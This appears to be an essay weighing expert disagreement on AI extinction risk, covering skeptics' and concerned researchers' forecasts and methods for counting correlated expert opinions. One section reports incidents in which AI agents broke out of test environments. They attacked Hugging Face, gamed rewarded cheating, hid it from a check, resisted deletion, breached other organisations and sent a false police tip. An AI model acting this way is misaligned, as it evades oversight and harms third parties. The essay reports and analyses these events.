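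A different set of skeptics see AI as a tool. In his Senate statement, Ng compares AI to electricity and the internet, and points out that many fears about earlier general-purpose technologies proved unjustified. Mitchell is sympathetic to comparing LLMs with libraries. LeCun fits less well, because he wants to build machines that pursue objectives and plan their own actions. Even Ng departs from the comparison near the end of his statement, where he looks forward to everyone being able to hire "an army of smart, well-informed staff", who could disobey in ways that electrical devices can't.

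The tool view also may not be what causes the skeptics' doubt, because it is so close to their conclusion. Somebody who calls AI a controllable tool has already said that people can control it. To find out whether several skeptics made the same mistake, an outsider has to ask how each of them arrived at the view.

Some skeptics have drawn on the same writers. Mitchell quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on why benchmarks mislead. Ng cites them for the claim that today's AI is very good at avoiding accidental harm, which is part of his reasoning for a very low estimate of extinction risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about accidental harm, Ng's estimate loses some of its support. Mitchell's argument would be largely unaffected, because their point about benchmarks could still be right.

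Several skeptics also think like engineers. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told the newspaper Libération that the debate about superintelligence belongs largely to science fiction. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports that he attributed the attack on Hugging Face mainly to bad engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. LeCun gave much the same explanation, as did Ng's newsletter. Jordan also complained that many of the young people at AI companies who discuss extinction come from philosophy or the humanities and have never built products for real users.

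Field quotes a similar distinction from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Researchers who take an engineering approach start from problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse, while those who take a philosophical approach consider what very advanced systems would be like and accept thought experiments about things today's systems can't do. The engineering approach has worked well for most technologies, but it could mislead LeCun, Ng and Jordan if the worst faults appeared only in systems that people could no longer correct.

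But not all engineers become skeptics. Hinton and Bengio, who helped build the methods behind modern AI, did not. Jordan discounts Hinton partly because Hinton has never founded a company that offers real services to real people. By that standard, Mitchell, a career academic, wouldn't count either.

### Dislike of effective altruism

LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and a "complete disaster" when Forlini interviewed him. He said that people who work in AI safety usually have an agenda, and that effective altruists in AI companies suffer from "paranoia". He also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but LeCun thinks he is "totally into it".

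This matters because an expert with no ties to EA can still be influenced by it, if they react against it. Suppose that learning of EA's support for a claim made LeCun less likely to accept the claim, whether or not it was true. His opinion would then depend on EA's just as a loyal member's does, but in the opposite direction. An outsider would learn nothing from someone who always disagreed with EA except what EA thinks.

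It is harder to show that dislike of EA caused LeCun's skepticism. The disagreement could just as easily have caused the dislike, since people who think a fear is baseless may come to resent those who spread it. His arguments about evolution and guardrails also don't require EA to be wrong about anything else. The dislike may do more to bias how he treats new evidence. EA-funded researchers have done much of the work on whether AI systems resist control, and someone who considers them paranoid will be tempted to ignore their results.

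In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng says he respects the honesty of anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He is angry at an "anti-AI coalition" whose members, he writes, survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Jordan blames Silicon Valley's "libertarian lunatics" for reckless experiments and calls resignations like Coxon's a moralising performance, but he makes a partial exception for Bengio, who he says takes practical action on safety. Mitchell's case rests on what intelligence is and how to measure it, and doesn't depend on any opinion of EA.

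Hostility to EA doesn't always lead to skepticism either. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect society, distances itself from EA and from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. But it says it takes long-term risks from AI seriously, though it objects to making AGI the sole focus.

Suspicion of AI companies is more widespread. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* recounts that some critics who focus on AI's immediate harms believe the industry promotes stories about extinction for its own benefit. Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, thinks the stories help prevent meaningful rules, while Ng thinks they help companies obtain rules that shut out competitors. The two theories have opposite implications for policy,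 but both encourage people to dismiss a warning because of who benefits from it. This could lead people with very different politics to underestimate the danger.

### Famous dissenters

Journalists and event organisers also influence which skeptics the public hears. Forlini introduces LeCun as the only one of AI's three "godfathers" who isn't deeply concerned, which makes his dissent more newsworthy than the same opinion from an unknown professor. In August 2026, the organisers of a Las Vegas conference put Hinton on stage with Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The Current reported "starkly different perspectives" on AI's biggest risks, with Ng and Li on one side and Hinton on the other.

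Demand for such confrontations seems high. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, to a public debate in the autumn of 2026. Before Pinker had agreed, many podcasters and debating societies offered to host it, Alexander (2026) writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker preferred to exchange letters.

Selection of this kind makes some skeptics famous and gives audiences a poor idea of how many there are, but it doesn't explain why anyone became a skeptic. Organisers who invite two skeptics and one concerned expert have chosen that ratio. They also have reason to prefer people with firm opinions, so the public may hear more of LeCun's certainty than of Mitchell's more complicated doubts.

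The media also favour alarm. Responsible AI UK complains that headlines have been full of warnings from "doomers" for years. Jordan thinks reporters find it hard to ignore the subject once all the others are covering it. The coverage probably gives too much attention to both extremes and too little to researchers who see a small but real risk.

### Same teachers, different conclusions

Differences in training don't explain the split. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto when he gave a talk in Montreal and noticed Bengio, then a master's student, asking unusually good questions. He later hired Bengio at Bell Labs, according to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*. All three later took part in a Canadian research programme on learning in machines and brains, as described in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded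 the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*. They then shared the Turing Award, but LeCun still disagrees with the other two about the risk of extinction.

Jordan's students and colleagues are divided in the same way. He supervised Ng's doctorate, which could partly explain their similar views, but Bengio, who does fear the risk, also worked under him as a postdoctoral researcher.

Working together hasn't produced agreement either, since Amodei and Ng now take opposite sides on whether AI poses an extinction risk. Constantin notes that Ng worked with both Amodei and Altman early in their careers. Amodei joined Baidu in 2014, where he and Ng belonged to the team behind Deep Speech, a speech recognition system (成, 2026, *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*).

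A trait that both camps share can't explain why they disagree, but it could still make both wrong. For example, nearly all these researchers built their careers on neural networks and may overestimate what such systems can eventually do. That would be a reason to discount both Hinton's fears and LeCun's confidence that machines will one day match people in every domain.

Concerned experts' views also have common causes. Hinton and Russell both rely on the argument about dangerous subgoals. In August 2024 they joined Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in signing a letter supporting California's SB 1047 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*), and their signatures aren't four independent judgements. Younger researchers at AI companies often work among people who talk about extinction constantly, which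 could make the fear seem more obviously justified than it is. Hostility to opponents can distort judgement on this side as well. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts skeptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves little room for a skeptic to be right. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Field used his classification of objections to group the survey's statements.

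## How have the two camps' predictions fared?

If several experts rely on the same false premise, their forecasts should go wrong in the same way. Few of their statements can be checked for this, because most give no date and many are vague enough for the speaker to reinterpret later. Those that can be checked include embarrassing mistakes by both camps. Skeptics underestimated what systems built on LLMs would do in mathematics and programming, and Hinton badly misjudged how soon AI would make a profession obsolete.

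### What language models would never do

In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, Browning and LeCun predicted in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained only on language would never come close to matching people, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". They argued that words carry only a small part of what people know, since people also learn by watching and handling things. They also listed weaknesses that readers could check, saying that an LLM could explain long division but not do it, and that it had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph".

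That was a reasonable description of the LLMs of the time. But Browning and LeCun traced the weaknesses to the limits of language itself, which suggested they would last. Four years later, OpenAI's AI wrote a 166-page mathematical proof, which required remembering more than a paragraph. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

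Nobody has really tested LeCun's "never", so it has not failed. Developers now train their leading models on images as well as text, and reward them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, so LeCun is right that today's systems are more than text predictors. But his forecast was then about a kind of machine that companies soon moved beyond, and it would have badly misled anyone who used it to guess what those companies would achieve.

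LeCun was blunter in March 2024, when he said in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan", though he allowed that they might do such things in a very primitive way. He compared an LLM to a distracted person who answers an easy question without working out the answer first. The proofs of 2026 make his claim about reasoning very hard to defend, unless the systems that wrote them no longer count as LLMs.

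LeCun's examples from the physical world have lasted better. In the same interview he said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026 he was still asking why AI could win mathematical Olympiads but not do housework. He went too far when he added that there were no self-driving cars, because driverless taxis already carried passengers in several cities. But he also said that developers have had millions of hours of driving data, and the gap between that and a teenager's 20 hours is real.

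LeCun's best-known calculation has changed more than his conclusion. He compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child sees in four years, or about 16,000 waking hours:

| When | Training text | A child's visual data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10 trillion word pieces at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes | 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes | The child sees 50 times as much |
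| November 2026 | 20–30 trillion word pieces at 3 bytes each, or up to about 100 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second, or roughly 100 terabytes | About equal |

His estimate for the optic nerve fell to a tenth of its earlier value, and his estimate for the text grew about fivefold. He can no longer argue, as he could in 2024, that LLMs have seen far too little data, only that text is the wrong kind of data. He still concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, had objected in 2024 that people have already packed a lot of knowledge into language, so a byte of text may teach a machine more than a byte of video.

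Mitchell's record is harder to judge because she seldom makes forecasts. Her examples of AI's weaknesses, such as conversation in 2021 and the kiwi problem later, have tended to go out of date as new models appeared. But her broader point that AI's abilities are jagged has held up well, since AI can prove theorems but can't clear a table.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding "It might be 10 years". Ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, yet hospitals can't find enough of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their average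 salary rose 9% in a year, to $571,000 in 2025.

Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That is a fair defence of part of his forecast, since employment figures don't measure how well AI reads scans. One reason is that the American public health insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. But his defence doesn't justify his advice about training, which would have made today's shortage worse.

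Quiroz-Gutierrez gives several reasons for the error. Reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and doctors who save time on it spend more on the others. AI also made scans quicker and cheaper, which increased demand. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted much of this, because they expect jobs and institutions to change far more slowly than the technology. The episode is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, including his current suggestion that the danger may arrive within ten years. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger itself, because a machine wouldn't need institutional approval to escape human control.

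The best-known warnings of 2023 are harder to check. The Statement on AI Risk gave no date. That June, Bengio said machines smarter than people might be three or thirty years away, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before the 2050s. This vagueness protects the reputations of the people who feared AI, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging them.

Humanity's survival since then is also very weak evidence about which camp is right, because both would have expected it. In the 2023 forecasting study, the concerned group's final median estimate was a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is a chance of about 0.9% in the first three and a half years. The concerned group would have given survival until now a probability of about 99%, and the skeptics nearly 100%.

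Some of the warnings from September 2026 will be easier to check. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. If either happens, his forecast won't be tested. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% but apparently set no deadline.

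### Mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that these equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops infinite values. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

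AI can also now solve nearly all the problems in one of the hardest mathematical tests. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These results count against skeptics who said that LLMs couldn't reason and would soon reach their limits. They favour Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds in 2023 because AI was improving faster than they had expected. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed also supports their view.

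LeCun now says that AI merely replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software, as 박 reported from Seoul. It makes sense to treat those two fields separately, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so an AI can practise on millions of problems without a person marking its work. Most other work can't be checked that way. But LeCun made no exception for mathematics when he told Fridman that LLMs can't really reason, and an exception added after the results are in doesn't count as a forecast.

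LeCun has also kept using driving as his test. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was on its way and that people must not hand over control to it. LeCun joked that an AI which still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). He is right if superintelligence has to be better than people at nearly everything. The test is less useful for assessing danger, because an AI could do enormous harm through computers without being able to drive.

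### Does a proof need a new idea?

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman offers a stronger reply to the mathematical results. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the proofs are correct but denies that they show AI can invent new concepts, or improve itself without people. He studies the stability of black holes and isn't a machine learning researcher, so he shouldn't be counted among the skeptical experts, but he is well placed to judge what the proofs are worth.

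Klainerman's favourite contrast is between two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, which transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI is learning to do what Abel did. It works best when people have already stated the question and developed the relevant methods, and it can then search for a route to the answer. He asks "What is the loss function for discovering algebra, calculus, evolution" and the other great theories, meaning the score a machine would have to improve to find them.

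He considers the Navier–Stokes result technically impressive but says it reveals little about real fluids, because the solutions that blow up are extremely artificial and probably unstable. He thinks the more important question, whether solutions stay smooth in all but exceptional cases, remains far beyond both people and AI. Other mathematicians have also learned little from the proof so far; James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

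The source of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for most of a year with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published related proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster credits two other mathematicians with the ideas behind their approach. OpenAI said that the pair's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system but, according to The Batch, did not comment on whether it had trained on their earlier work. If it had, the result would be weaker evidence that AI can find a proof on its own.

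Klainerman concedes more about self-improvement than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that one existing system rewrites its own programming tools and tests the changes, and that another, AlphaEvolve, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he argues that people set the goals and the tests in both cases. He compares the search for self-sustaining improvement to attempts to create a living cell from simple chemicals, where chemists have made many of the parts but can't get them to keep one another going.

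The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that impressive parts add up to the whole. But AI can speed up its own development even if it still needs people. METR's estimate, published a month after his paper, describes a case in between, where people still direct the research and AI provides most of the acceleration. Many improvements to AI may also require only thousands of small changes that a machine can propose and test, rather than a concept as original as Galois's.

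Klainerman's disagreement with Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, should be easier to settle. In July Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible and expects the important new ideas to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future. He will have been wrong about what he thinks matters most if AI starts producing concepts that mathematicians adopt.

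### Agents that left their test environments

Even if AI becomes far better than people at inventing concepts, that will not show whether people can control it. The mathematical results mainly threaten the argument that AI is too weak to be dangerous, on which Mitchell relies more than LeCun. His claim that engineers can build obedient machines would survive any number of theorems. The more relevant evidence is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did things their developers had not intended. July's attack on Hugging Face was the most serious, but The Batch describes others at four companies:

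| Developer | What its agents did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki for programmers, sharing answers and ways around network restrictions; gained non-public access to an Australian government service for health statistics, though not to patient records |
| Anthropic | Breached three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests; sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website |
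| Google | Got into three companies' systems after a testing firm's mistake gave them internet access, though Google says they stopped before finishing |
| Meta | Changed a real website's database after a similar mistake |

OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on its own training, which had rewarded cheating, and partly on tasks the agents had no way to finish. Agents also picked up goals from one another. They were trying to hide their cheating from a check that OpenAI's grading program never ran. Hugging Face examined 17,600 actions the agents had taken on its systems and traced most of them to faulty test set-ups and poor monitoring.

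LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside leaky containment built by companies that often don't understand basic cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Ng's newsletter likewise recommends better engineering. Both can point to the companies' response, since Anthropic then cut all its internal tests off from the live internet and OpenAI did the same for its riskier ones. People noticed the failures, repaired what they could and are still in charge, which is roughly how LeCun expects AI to become safe.

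Concerned experts see the same events as an early, mild case of what they fear. OpenAI had only asked its agents to solve a test, but they broke into another company. OpenAI's explanation is that training had taught them something it didn't want. The agents' resistance to deletion resembles that of Russell's coffee robot, and their break-in fits Bengio's warning about companies' security.

The two readings are compatible, because the agents were trained badly enough to try to escape and weren't properly contained. But the incidents count against one of LeCun's forecasts. In 2023 he said that people wouldn't build advanced AI if they couldn't make it safe, and several leading companies have since kept building agents they failed to contain. He could answer that these agents weren't advanced enough to threaten humanity, and that companies would take more care if they were. That is possible,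 but companies haven't always used the better safeguards available to them.

None of this shows what would happen with a much stronger system. The developers could switch their agents off and investigate afterwards, so LeCun and Bengio would both have expected people to prevail. They disagree about agents that are better at avoiding correction than people are at imposing it, and nobody has yet observed such agents.

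### Who has changed their mind?

Few prominent experts have switched camps since Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in the spring of 2023. LeCun, Ng and Mitchell still doubt the risk of extinction. Gary Marcus has moved furthest among the skeptics. He raised his estimate to about 3% because he grew more worried about reckless people in charge of AI, not because LLMs had impressed him.

Rapid progress has changed the minds of some people who aren't machine learning researchers. The mathematical results led Dwarkesh Patel to expect superintelligence years earlier than he had before, and new reasoning models helped persuade Dean Ball to support a California safety law. Both changed their views about how capable AI is or soon will be, but someone can do that and still agree with LeCun that engineers will keep it under control.

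Shifts towards skepticism are harder to find and mostly concern narrower questions. Hinton now expects radiologists to work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has more recently argued that it may transform and expand some kinds of work. Neither man has become less worried about catastrophe as a result.

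LeCun may have become more doubtful about timing. In 2025 he thought machines might match people in every domain within a decade. Asked at the Indian summit in February 2026 whether superintelligence would come soon, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, because surpassing people could take machines much longer than matching them. But if he expects a long delay between matching and surpassing, his disagreement with most concerned experts extends beyond LLMs to how quickly AI would improve once it could do its own research.

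## How should an outsider weigh the two camps?

An outsider who can't judge the technical arguments can still look for evidence about the people who make them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
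- what third parties think of their competence, including degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right

Credentials don't help much here, since both camps include Turing laureates. Each camp also has interests to protect and bad forecasts to explain.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves. Only a specialist can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to check by looking up. This test works poorly for extinction, because if the concerned experts are right, nobody will be left to confirm it. An outsider has to rely on their forecasts about other things, such as theorems or radiologists, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

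Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks a bias that affects a whole field matters more, because a novice who seeks a second opinion will get the same bias again. Machine learning researchers could be biased towards thinking their products are safe, and AI safety researchers towards thinking their work is necessary.

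### When do the numbers count?

More people holding a view doesn't always mean more evidence for it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

He proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. Their combined likelihood ratio is:

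X's ratio × P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X in both cases, so the fraction equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman would trust evolutionary scientists over creationists even if there were more creationists.

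Other philosophers have mostly asked what the disagreeing experts themselves should do. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give the opinion of someone as reliable as you the same weight as your own. Hinton does something similar when he lowers his estimate because other people disagree. Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out whether the original evidence supports either opinion, and he thinks both the evidence and the opinions count. Jennifer Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, argues that how far you should move depends on how well justified your initial confidence was.

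An outsider with no opinion to defend can avoid much of that dispute, and Elga and Kelly agree that independence matters when counting opinions. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Elga's principle that another opinion should move you only to the extent that it is independent of those you have already counted, and Kelly's warning that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

Lackey later challenged this principle. If one expert relies on another but first checks the reasoning, the second opinion seems to be worth something even though it depends on the first. Barnett replies that the second opinion depends completely on the first if, before hearing either, you could be certain that knowing the first would let you predict the second. A real check might have failed, so you couldn't have been certain that the two experts would agree, and their agreement is some evidence.

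His main example is a logic exam. Beth gets five questions in six right, so any one of her answers has an 83% chance of being correct. If Chad gives the same answer, how much more confident you should be depends on how he reached it.

| How Chad reaches his answer | Chance that it is right when he and Beth agree |
|---|---|
| He copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| He copies her but catches half of her mistakes | 91% |
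| He works alone and is as reliable as Beth | 96% |
| He is as reliable as Beth, but they never err on the same question | 100% |

The 91% assumes that Chad never rejects a right answer from Beth. She is right in 10 of 12 cases, and Chad misses her error in one of the other two, so they agree in 11 cases and are right in 10 of them. An expert who carefully tests someone else's argument, as Hinton may have done with the argument about subgoals, resembles this version of Chad.

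In Barnett's last and most surprising case, agreement between two people who tend to disagree can be better evidence than agreement between two independent people. LeCun and Byrnes disagree about a great deal, but both say that nobody has yet worked out how to design the objectives for LeCun's proposed AI. An outsider should give their agreement more weight than another endorsement of LeCun's design by one of his admirers.

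People's judgments can also be dependent even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges a chicken to be female from how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge it to be male from how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Since the millions were certain to agree with each other, their judgments count as only one, and an onlooker should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female.

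Researchers could be in a similar position if they all assume that engineers make new technologies safe by gradual improvement, or that a more intelligent species displaces a less intelligent one. Their views together would count for somewhat more than one opinion, because people apply such rules of thumb differently and some notice when a rule doesn't fit.

Barnett's words "in advance" are an important safeguard. An outsider should judge how dependent the experts are on one another, based on how they work and what they read, before considering which side they took. Otherwise the outsider can too easily find a common cause for the opinions they dislike.

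### A worked example

Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that the risk from AI is substantial. Suppose also that each expert voices concern with probability 0.6 if the risk is substantial and 0.3 if it isn't, and otherwise voices skepticism. Each concerned expert then doubles the odds, because the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each skeptic multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, which cuts them by a little less than half.

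Hinton and Bengio against LeCun, Ng and Mitchell makes two concerned experts and three skeptics. If all five are independent, the odds are 2 × 2 × 4/7 × 4/7 × 4/7, or about 0.75 to 1. Dividing 0.75 by 1.75 gives a probability of 43%. Other assumptions about dependence give very different answers.

| Assumption | Odds that the risk is substantial | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 0.75 | 43% |
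| The three skeptics count as one | 2.29 | 70% |
| The two concerned experts count as one | 0.37 | 27% |
| Each camp counts as one | 1.14 | 53% |
| The skeptics would say the same whatever the truth | 4 | 80% |
| The concerned experts would say the same whatever the truth | 0.19 | 16% |

The inputs are invented, and different ones would change every row. An outsider who started at 10% instead of 50% would reach 8% in the first row and 31% in the fifth. The same five opinions support anything from 16% to 80% in the table, depending on how the outsider thinks the experts formed them. Someone who says only that most experts are on one side therefore leaves out the most important information, which is how those experts reached their view.

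These are probabilities that the risk is substantial, not probabilities of extinction. Suppose a substantial risk means a 10% chance of extinction, and the chance is otherwise 0.01%. An outsider at 43% should then put extinction at about 4.3%, nearly all of it from 0.43 × 10%. The lowest and highest rows give about 1.6% and 8%. That range is still wide, but a person might well support the same precautions at both ends.

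### How many experts is a group worth?

Real experts are seldom fully independent or mere copies of each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information such a group provides. The result for the simplest case, which Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate, is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

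Here n is the number of experts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two experts' errors. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they always make the same error.

The formula is based on how far wrong the experts' average is likely to be. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of n independent experts has variance σ²/n. If the experts' errors have correlation ρ with one another, the variance grows to σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have that variance.

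Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 2, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
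| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains the limit by dividing the group's error into individual errors and an error the members share. Averaging over more people reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, their average estimate of the danger would be no more reliable than the average from ten independent experts. It would still be a good measure of what researchers believe, because that depends on how well the sample represents the field.

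The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. A field divided into two camps breaks the second assumption, since people are probably more alike within a camp than between camps. In some such cases, *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) can give only upper and lower limits for the number of independent experts a group is equivalent to.

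The formula is also meant for numerical estimates rather than verdicts such as "concerned" or "skeptical", but it can roughly show how partial dependence affects the worked example. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) shows that in a simple statistical model the weight of evidence, meaning the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, grows with the effective number of experts instead of the headcount. With a correlation of 0.5 inside each camp and none between them, the two concerned experts count as 1.33 independent experts and the three skeptics as 1.5. The odds become 2^1.33 × (4/7)^1.5, or 1.09, which is a probability of 52%.

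If the correlation were 0.5 among all five experts, whichever side they were on, the result would be about 48%. Correlation across the whole field makes everyone's opinion worth less, so the result moves back towards the outsider's starting estimate, whereas correlation within only one camp makes the other camp's opinions count for more.

Nobody knows the correlation for experts on AI risk, because measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. Some other fields have these. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine who predicted how many pages the magazine would sell, all from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies, in economic modelling, found correlations between experts of 0.82 to 0.96. These figures may overstate dependence, since the formula uses the correlation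 between experts' errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

When the experts are AI models, computer scientists can measure how correlated their errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. Five small models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right far more often (91–93% of the time), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. People aren't language models, but this is a good reason not to assume that experts are independent just because they are excellent and work for different employers.

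Independence isn't enough, though, since two people who answer by flipping coins are independent but know nothing. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. The best person to add to a group knows something about the question and makes different mistakes from the others.

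Broomell and Budescu also find that the evidence itself can make experts agree. Two researchers may study different benchmarks and think their opinions are independent. If scores on all benchmarks tend to rise together and all exaggerate what AI can do outside the test, both researchers will be wrong in the same way.

### Should an outsider average the estimates?

Many people would combine two probabilities by averaging them. The arithmetic mean of Ng's one in 10 million and Bengio's 2023 figure of about 20% is about 10%.

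Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Ng's odds are about 0.0000001 to 1 and Bengio's are 0.25 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.00016 to 1, or about 0.016%. The two methods use the same estimates, but one answer is more than 600 times the other.

The choice of method matters much less for ordinary disagreements. Estimates of 60% and 80% have an arithmetic mean of 70% and a geometric mean of 71%. The trouble comes from estimates very close to zero. The arithmetic mean barely depends on how small Ng's estimate is, so it would still be 10% if he had said one in 10 billion, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.0005%. If even one person said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever everyone else thought.

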